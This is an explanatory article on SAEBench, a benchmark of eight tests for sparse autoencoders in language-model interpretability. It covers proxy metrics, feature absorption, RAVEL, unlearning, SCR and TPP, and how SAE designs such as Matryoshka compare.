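# SAEBench: evaluating sparse autoencoders by downstream usefulness

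## Sparse autoencoders and why a benchmark was needed

SAEBench is a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that researchers use to study the inside of large language models. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and thirteen co-authors released a beta in December 2024 and a full version in March 2025. SAEs are a tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. By 2024 the field had many competing SAE designs but no agreed way to tell which were more useful, because most papers compared how well the designs reproduced a model's internal state rather than how useful they were.

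### What an SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, this vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts correspond to overlapping directions in the vector space and each entry mixes many concepts.

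An SAE takes in an activation vector and outputs an approximation of it, written as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers care less about the approximation than about which directions it uses, because they hope each direction represents a concept a person could name.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design, the ReLU SAE, in three formulas. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$, a decoder turns $h$ back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and training minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$:

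$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the biases $b_E$ and $b_D$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. Its row of $W_E$ determines when it is active, and its column of $W_D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a low L0 means high sparsity. With a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 80, about half a percent of the latents are active on a typical token.

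The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, but a count provides no gradient for training, so the loss uses the sum instead. The decoder's columns have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking $h$ and enlarging $W_D$ to match.

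The substitute has a cost. Take a single latent that ought to fire with strength $a$. The loss is then $(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is lowest at $h = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly even when it has found the right direction. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs aim to remove it. SAEBench compares the ReLU baseline with six of them:

- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty, and $k$ sets L0 directly.
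- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises L0 itself by means of an approximate gradient.
- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, decide in one step which latents fire and in another how strongly, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first step.
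- P-anneal, from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, penalises the sum of $h_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which moves the penalty towards a plain count.
- Matryoshka BatchTopK adds a hierarchy to BatchTopK, with latents at several levels of generality.

### The proxy metrics

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. They relied instead on two proxy metrics that need no labels, sparsity and reconstruction quality. Typically, they trained SAEs of an old and a new design at several values of L0, plotted reconstruction quality against L0, and counted the new design as progress if its curve was better. Bussmann and colleagues judged BatchTopK this way. They wrote that they had not directly assessed human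 interpretability, but expected BatchTopK's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two designs are similar.

One way to measure reconstruction is the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Another is to put $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. SAEBench uses the second for its loss-recovered score:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

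All three quantities are cross-entropy losses, so lower is better. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. For example, if the unmodified model has a loss of 2.5, zeros raise it to 10.5, and the reconstruction gives 2.7, then the score is (2.7 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5) = 0.975, or 97.5% of the loss recovered.

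The example also shows how the score overstates the quality of a reconstruction. Replacing activations in the middle of a model with zeros raises the loss so much that even a bad reconstruction scores near the top of the scale. A loss of 3.3 would be a serious decline for a language model, but it would still score 90%. Gao and colleagues report that their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss of GPT-4, OpenAI's model. Yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

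### How a good reconstruction can mislead

An SAE can do well on both proxies and explain nothing, so a more careful loss score would not be enough. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both use the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It can have a separate latent for every activation vector that the model might produce. Exactly one latent fires each time and the reconstruction is perfect, so no SAE could score better on either proxy. But this SAE is a lookup table that never breaks an activation into parts, and two activations that share a concept have no latent in common. Gao and colleagues call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

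Widening an SAE moves it some way toward infinite width, and the visible effect is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE often has several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider splitting necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to find and understand, and some purposes call for the finer distinction. However, the proxies don't measure how far an SAE has split its concepts.

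Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its role. The standard example, from Chanin and colleagues, is the concept "starts with S" and the word "short". If their directions $s$ and $t$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the activation on the token "short" contains $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each concept fires both at strength 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent's direction is $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can produce the same reconstruction by firing alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, even though the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short".

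Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the effect first on artificial data with four known features, using an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, that pair showed absorption, while the SAE still recovered the other two features. Absorption therefore results from the hierarchy between concepts combined with the pressure for sparsity.

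They then traced a case in a Gemma Scope SAE from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. To test whether latent 1085 also carried the first letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a labelled concept from activations, and used its direction as the model's direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as latent 6510, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other tokens, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablation, which means setting a latent to zero, confirmed that latent 1085 carried the first letter. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when they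 first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

Someone who inspected latent 6510 through its strongest examples would never notice the gap. This matters if a latent is meant to catch every instance of a concept such as deception or bias. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. The rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, which are the ones a researcher would build to improve the proxy scores. The evidence comes from a single task, the spelling of first letters, so it is less clear how often absorption affects more important concepts. Even for that task, their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed role.

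There is also a more general argument that reconstruction does not determine the individual latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes it for a linear autoencoder, which has neither the ReLU nor the sparsity penalty. With decoder $W$ and encoder $W^\top$, the reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. Rotating the latents with any orthogonal matrix $Q$ changes the decoder to $WQ$ but leaves the reconstruction the same, since $WQQ^\top W^\top x = WW^\top x$. A signal that was in one latent may now be spread over two. In a real SAE, the sparsity term rules out most such rotations because a spread-out code needs more active latents, so the proof establishes only that the latents can change while the reconstruction stays the same.

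Their experiments suggest that they sometimes do. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open research model, on its own output for five generations and fine-tuned the original SAE on each new generation. Reconstruction returned most of the way to the level of a control group trained on real text. Probes that read only the top few latents stayed worse than in the control, while probes that read all the latents showed little or no damage, so the information was still there but no longer concentrated in a few latents. On Gemma-2-2B they found no robust loss of this kind.

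The proxies still have value. Optimising them produced many interpretable latents, and an SAE that reconstructs badly has lost part of what it should explain. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

### The benchmark and its suite of SAEs

Other researchers had already looked for better measures. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues dealt with the lack of ground truth by studying language models trained only on transcripts of chess or Othello games. The rules of the game determine what is true of the board at each move, such as whether a knight is on f3. Chess has 768 such combinations of piece and square. For each combination, they found the latent that detected it best, then averaged those latents' accuracy scores. The method does not work for ordinary text, and even for chess the researchers choose which properties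 of the board to test.

Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, a mechanism that earlier work had mapped. They built a dictionary of directions from labelled examples and compared SAEs with it. Such a supervised dictionary provides a firm standard, but building one for a new task requires detailed knowledge of that task. Gao and colleagues tried 61 labelled classification datasets, among other measures, and found the results noisy. Each of these efforts covered one aspect of quality, and most developers kept optimising reconstruction at a given sparsity.

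SAEBench combines several such measures. Karvonen and colleagues released the beta on 10 December 2024 with a project page, also titled *SAEBench* (2024). They released version 1.0 in March 2025 and published the paper in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Loss recovered is one of the eight tests. The others check whether single latents match known concepts, whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to, and whether different concepts sit in different latents, so that a user can change one without changing the others.

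SAEBench sets five requirements for its design. The tests should be diverse, so that a gain in one respect cannot hide a loss in another. Adding a new test should be easy. Testing one SAE should take no more than one to two hours, a single script should run everything, and the results should be reproducible. The paper reports that testing an SAE of width 16k takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after a one-time setup of about two and a half hours.

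SAEBench reports its scores separately instead of merging them into one number. The tests differ in scale and noise, and someone who wants readable latents has different priorities from someone who wants a faithful reconstruction. Any average would need arbitrary weights and would hide the trade-offs that the benchmark is meant to show. The drawback is that SAEBench names no overall winner, so users have to decide which tests matter for their purpose.

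A fair comparison also needs comparable SAEs, but published ones often differ in training data, width and sparsity all at once. L0 can be hard to match even within one study. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the original JumpReLU evaluation compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained their own suite, which covers all 252 combinations of the seven designs, three widths (4k, 16k and 65k latents), six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640) and two model layers (layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B). They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of text in the same order.

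The SAEs are not perfectly matched, because designs that control sparsity through a penalty can miss their target L0, and wider SAEs use more computation for the same number of tokens. The suite also covers only one layer from each of two fairly small models, so it cannot show whether a ranking holds elsewhere. However, training SAEs at this scale is cheap, so others can add their own designs. In a comment under the forum announcement of *SAEBench* (2024), Karvonen put the cost of training six SAEs of width 16k on Gemma-2-2B, using 200 million tokens, at about one dollar. In late 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested new quality measures on several SAE families, including this suite.

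## How the eight tests work

Loss recovered measures an SAE's reconstruction as a whole, while the other seven tests concern its latents. Automated interpretability, sparse probing and feature absorption record which latents fire on which text, and how strongly, without changing them. RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP change the values of chosen latents and measure the effect on the language model or on a classifier.

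In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still fired on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing score at about 0.86. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to roughly zero. High scores on automated interpretability and sparse probing are therefore evidence only about the encoder.

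According to the *SAE Bench* package page, testing one SAE of width 16k on Gemma-2-2B takes about 115 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup takes about 177 minutes beforehand, but later SAEs can reuse it. The total is slightly higher than in the paper because it includes sae-probes, a second version of sparse probing.

| Test | What happens to the latents | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
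|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (with other basic measures) | Unchanged; the reconstruction goes into the model | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | Read only | 9 | 0 |
| Sparse probing | Read only | 3 | 15 |
| Sparse probing, sae-probes version | Read only | 5 | 25 |
| Feature absorption | Read only | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | Some take values from another entity | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Some become negative when they fire | 10 | 33 |
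| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Some become zero | 6 | 22 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Some become zero | 2 | 5 |

### Automated interpretability

This test measures how well a short plain-language description predicts when a latent fires. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents, excluding those that never fire, and runs the SAE over two million tokens of text, split into 128-token sequences. For each latent, it collects the sequences with the strongest activations, plus others sampled with probability proportional to their activation, and marks the tokens on which the latent fires. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then writes a description based on these examples.

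A judge, also GPT-4o mini, then receives the description and 14 unmarked sequences in random order. Two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two come from the activation-weighted draw, and ten are random text. The judge predicts which sequences activate the latent, and the latent's score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly.

Most latents don't activate on most text, so a judge that answered "no" all 14 times would usually be right about the ten random sequences and score 71%. This leaves a fairly narrow range of useful scores above that baseline. The 65k-width Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested averaged 84%.

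A high score means the descriptions fit the clear cases. Weak activations seldom appear among the 14 sequences, so a latent that also activates weakly on unrelated text can still score well. The test also doesn't measure whether the latent affects the model's behavior.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept and looks for latents that match it. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse, a text is in French, or a piece of code is in Python. The other datasets cover product reviews and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, all cut to 128 tokens.

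The SAE encodes every token of a text, and SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the tokens. It then keeps the $k$ latents whose means differ most between the positive and negative examples. Suppose one latent averages 0.9 on French texts and 0.1 on others, and a second averages 2.0 and 1.9. The differences are 0.8 and 0.1, so the first ranks higher. SAEBench then trains a logistic regression probe on only the chosen latents and reports its accuracy on the test examples.

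Karvonen and colleagues run the test with $k$ at 1, 2 and 5 but focus on 1, where the probe amounts to a cut-off on a single latent. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one latent separates the two classes well, even though the SAE's training didn't use the labels. As Chanin points out, the latent can also fire weakly where it shouldn't with little loss of accuracy, because the probe can learn its own threshold. The test also doesn't show that the model uses the latent's information.

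The sae-probes version, which joined SAEBench after publication, applies the same idea to 113 yes-or-no tasks. It comes from a study that compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes. Its probe has an L1 penalty on the weights, and cross-validation sets the penalty's strength by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. With more tasks, the average depends less on any one dataset, and cross-validation makes it depend less on how the probe was set up. The package page for *SAE Probes Benchmark* also lists settings with scarce or unbalanced training data, but recommends the "normal" setting for a standard benchmark.

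Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Chanin ran both on the same SAE, which scored 0.722 on the original version and 0.763 on sae-probes at $k = 1$. At $k = 5$, it scored higher on the original version (0.852) than on sae-probes (0.800).

### Feature absorption

The absorption test measures how much of an SAE's first-letter information lies outside the latents that appear to detect first letters. It uses the model's vocabulary tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and holds back a fifth of them for testing. SAEBench trains a probe for each letter on the model's activations for the remaining tokens. The probe's direction, a unit vector $p$, again serves as the model's direction for that letter.

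SAEBench next identifies the main latents for the letter. The first is the one a sparse probe with $k = 1$ selects. To allow for feature splitting, SAEBench adds another latent whenever doing so raises the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

A latent that fires with strength $a_i$ and has decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i \, d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction. If the main latents together contribute less than the activation itself has along $p$, SAEBench counts the other latents with a positive contribution as absorbing latents. The absorption on that token is their share of the total:

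$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}$$

Suppose the activation on "short" has a component of 4 along the "starts with S" direction. The main latents contribute 3, and a latent for the word "short" contributes 1. Absorption on this token is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. If the main latents contributed the full 4, absorption would be 0. SAEBench averages absorption over the test tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, then subtracts the average from 1 so that a higher score is better. An average absorption of 0.25 gives a score of 0.75.

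Chanin and colleagues originally measured absorption by ablating the absorbing latent and measuring the effect on the model's spelling. This fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token position. The new formula works at any layer and also catches the partial and shared cases of absorption that the original measure missed. In the beta, Karvonen and colleagues required an absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along $p$. The full version has no such minimum, so it also counts small incidental contributions, and absorption scores from the two releases aren't comparable.

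Since the test still covers only spelling, an SAE could score well and have a latent for mammals that fails to fire on pigs.

### RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) measures whether editing the latents can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. In the standard example, the edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan, while its output for the city's language remains French.

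SAEBench uses cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, since an edit to a fact that the model doesn't know would be meaningless. The edit has four steps:

1. The SAE encodes the model's activations on "Paris" and on "Tokyo". If a name has several tokens, SAEBench uses the last one.
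2. A mask with one on-off switch per latent determines which of Tokyo's values replace those of Paris.
3. The SAE decodes the mixed set of latents, and the result replaces the activation on "Paris".
4. The model completes prompts about the country of Paris and the language that people speak there.

SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 examples, half about the attribute that should change and half about the attributes that should stay the same. It scores the mask on 3,000 other examples. The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, here to Japan. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its value, here French. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two.

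The cause and isolation scores can differ widely. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports a cause score of 0.71 and an isolation score of 0.46 for the countries of cities in one Gemma-2-2B SAE, for a combined score of 0.58. For the fields of laureates, the same SAE scored 0.80 and 0.95, for a combined score of 0.87. The appendix of Chanin's audit swaps the names and calls the combined score "isolation", but its numbers fit the definition used here because a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736 average to the 0.706 it lists for disentanglement.

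The overall score averages cause and isolation, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause, 1 for isolation and 0.5 overall. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence unless the cause score is also high. A high overall score does not imply one latent per attribute, since the formula does not depend on how many latents the mask swaps. It also does not mean that a person could find those latents, because the mask was trained on labelled examples to select them.

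### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures whether an SAE can suppress a model's knowledge of one subject without harming the rest. SAEBench uses hazardous biology as the subject and tests the model's knowledge of it with multiple-choice questions. SAEBench selects latents that fire often on text about the subject and rarely on ordinary encyclopedia text. Whenever one of these latents fires, SAEBench sets it to a negative value, which pushes the model's activation away from that latent's direction.

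The score uses two accuracies, one on the target subject and one on four unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history. Both use only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so both start at 100%. SAEBench tries the intervention at several strengths and keeps only the settings that leave accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%. Of these, it takes the one with the lowest accuracy on the target. Suppose a strong setting cuts accuracy to 40% on the target and 97% on the unrelated subjects, while a milder one cuts it to 75% and 99.5%. Only the milder setting counts, so the SAE's result is 75%. An SAE that reached 60% within the same limit would do better.

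The result is a best case because it comes from the most successful of several settings. The test checks for side effects in only four school and college subjects, so fluency or writing ability could suffer without changing the score. The test is also limited because Gemma-2-2B performed well enough for a meaningful measurement on only one of the available question sets.

### Why SCR and TPP set latents to zero

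The RAVEL and unlearning tests both steer the model by setting latents to new values. Karvonen and colleagues argue that steering a few important latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Suppose ten latents each contribute 1 to a concept's direction, for a total of 10. If an intervention sets two of them to −4, those two contribute −8 and the other eight contribute 8, so the total is zero and the concept is removed even though only a fifth of the relevant latents were changed.

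Ablating the same two latents would leave 8 of the original 10. Removing the concept by ablation requires finding nearly all the latents that carry it, so ablation is a stricter test of whether a small group of latents captures the whole concept (completeness). SCR and TPP also check whether other concepts sit in other latents (isolation).

Both tests come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, and they choose latents in the same way. SAEBench trains a linear probe for a concept and gives every latent an attribution score:

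$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and the bars denote the latent's mean activation on texts with and without the concept. The score is large only if the latent shifts the probe's output and fires differently on the two kinds of text. A latent with $d \cdot P = 0.5$ and mean activations of 2.0 and 0.4 scores 0.8. If the two means were equal, the score would be 0, however strongly the latent affects the probe.

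After zeroing the chosen latents, SAEBench adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any change in accuracy comes from zeroing them. The RAVEL test omits this correction because including it slightly lowered the scores.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR tests whether ablating a few latents can stop a classifier from using a cue it should not use. It automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects latents and removes those that look irrelevant to the task.

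One case uses short biographies with labels for profession and gender. SAEBench builds a biased training set in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, then trains a linear classifier on it to tell professors from nurses. The classifier therefore picks up both profession and gender. SAEBench then evaluates it on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. A classifier that relied on gender alone would be right half the time.

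Suppose the biased classifier scores 65% on the balanced set. A second classifier, which learned profession without the misleading correlation, scores 95% and marks the best result to hope for. SAEBench trains a separate probe for gender, ablates the $k$ latents with the largest attribution to it, and runs the biased classifier again without retraining. If accuracy rises to 80%, the score is:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.65}{0.95 - 0.65} = 0.5$$

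The ablation closes half the gap. If the "gender" latents also carried much of the information about profession, accuracy might fall to 59% instead, and the score would be −0.2.

SAEBench also runs the reverse experiment on the same classifier, ablating profession latents to improve the prediction of gender. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili explain, the reported score comes from whichever attribute the biased classifier initially predicts less accurately. The full test uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the cue is whether the review is positive.

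A high SCR score means a small set of latents holds most of the cue and little of what the classifier needs. A person might not recognise those latents as related to the cue, because SAEBench selects them by attribution alone. The 2024 version could also use a language model to filter out latents that did not look related to the concept. Karvonen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between SCR scores with and without the filter, and SAEBench dropped the filter to reduce costs. The classifier works on stored activations, so the test does not check whether the language model's own output becomes less biased.

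### Targeted Probe Perturbation

TPP needs only texts that fall into several classes, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. One TPP dataset contains biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and another uses five product categories.

SAEBench trains one probe per class to distinguish it from a mix of the others. For each class it ablates the $k$ latents with the highest attribution and measures the accuracy of all five probes. SCR uses the absolute size of the attribution, since a latent can push towards either gender. TPP uses the signed value, because only latents that favour the class are of interest. With invented accuracies, ablating the attorney latents might give:

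| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Accountant | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Architect | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Dentist | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Filmmaker | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The score for a class is the drop in its own probe minus the mean drop in the others. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after SAEBench ablates the latents of class $i$, then with $m$ classes:

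$$\text{TPP}_i = (A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

For attorneys this is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The SAE's score is the mean over all classes. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with the subtractions reversed, which would give −0.19 here and a negative score for every good SAE. Reported scores are positive, and *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also states the formula in terms of drops.

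*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) describes TPP as a check on selectivity that complements SCR, because an ablation may have its intended effect and still damage other concepts. A high TPP score rules out much of that damage, but only within the same group of classes. Latents that separate attorneys from dentists could still be entangled with gender or writing style.

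Low TPP scores are harder to interpret. SCR divides by the largest possible improvement, but TPP is a plain difference, so an ablation that affects only the intended probe still scores close to zero if the effect is small. The scale also ends well below 1. If a probe starts at 95% accuracy and ablation reduces it to guessing between two equally common answers, the drop is 0.45.

### The choice of k

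SCR and TPP scores depend heavily on how many latents SAEBench ablates. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili give both for one Gemma-2-2B SAE:

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.365 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.401 | 0.201 |
| 500 | 0.349 | 0.395 |

TPP keeps rising as the ablation gets larger. SCR peaks at 100 and then falls, presumably because larger ablations start to remove information that the classifier needs.

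There is no principled way to choose $k$, because a concept may reasonably occupy one latent or several. In the 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues raised it until SAEs differed significantly. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues ran values from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, few enough latents for a person to inspect. They report that the relative performance of SAE designs stays consistent between 5 and 50 but not at 500. Others use 10, including Chanin, who treats it as the standard setting. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same $k$. Even then, the fraction of latents used depends on the SAE's width. Twenty latents are about 0.5% of an SAE with about 4,000 latents but only 0.03% of one with about 65,000.

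## How SAE variants compare with each other and with simpler methods

Karvonen and colleagues report that five of the seven designs in the SAEBench suite (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal) often score similarly on the tests. These five were designed mainly to improve reconstruction. ReLU usually scores lower than they do. Matryoshka BatchTopK reconstructs somewhat less well than the leading designs at low L0, but it does best on most tests of whether different latents represent different concepts.

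### How a Matryoshka SAE works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the design, whose name refers to Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each activation once, with all its latents. During training, a Matryoshka SAE also reconstructs it from smaller groups of latents, each of which contains the group before it. On Gemma-2-2B the groups were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

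$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term, taken from TopK SAEs, that discourages latents from permanently ceasing to activate. The BatchTopK rule is applied once to select the active latents, and all five reconstructions use that selection.

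The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct every activation without the rest, so they reduce error most by covering broad concepts. A latent for mathematics, for example, lowers the error on more tokens than one for algebra. Later latents can represent algebra and geometry, but they can't replace the general latent because the smaller reconstructions don't use them.

The same pressure works against absorption. Consider again the token "short", whose activation contains $s + t$, and suppose that the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest group and the "short" latent only to the largest. If the "starts with S" latent fires, the small group reconstructs $s$ but misses $t$, giving an error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed it, no latent in the small group fires, and the error is $\lVert s + t \rVert^2 = 2$. The full set of latents reconstructs the token perfectly in both cases. Absorption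 still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now increases the small group's reconstruction error. This protection requires the two latents to be in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048, every term of the loss includes both, and the ordinary incentive to absorb returns.

Bussmann and colleagues show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-words latent that still fired on "Lily".

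On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka used an average of one latent to represent each first letter, while BatchTopK used three. Matryoshka's decoder directions also overlapped less, which suggests that fewer of its latents merge independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle". But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

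### Rankings at a width of 65k

Karvonen and colleagues rank BatchTopK first for loss recovered on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five score nearly the same. A researcher who judged designs by reconstruction alone would therefore have little reason to choose Matryoshka.

Matryoshka, however, scores best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP in the usual range of L0, up to about 200. The paper also ranks it best on sparse probing, but Karvonen and colleagues describe it on the project page as only near best. They put the margin on absorption and SCR at 30–40%. Matryoshka often loses its lead above an L0 of 200, and the lead may shrink or disappear at smaller widths.

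For the other designs too, reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of scores on other metrics. Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs, but P-anneal SAEs consistently do better on absorption. ReLU SAEs are worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Yet ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the highest scores on sparse probing with one latent. They also do about as well as the others on unlearning.

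Karvonen and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the Matryoshka design, so other comparisons are a useful check. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. This supports SAEBench's main finding, although artificial activations may lack much of the structure found in a real model's activations.

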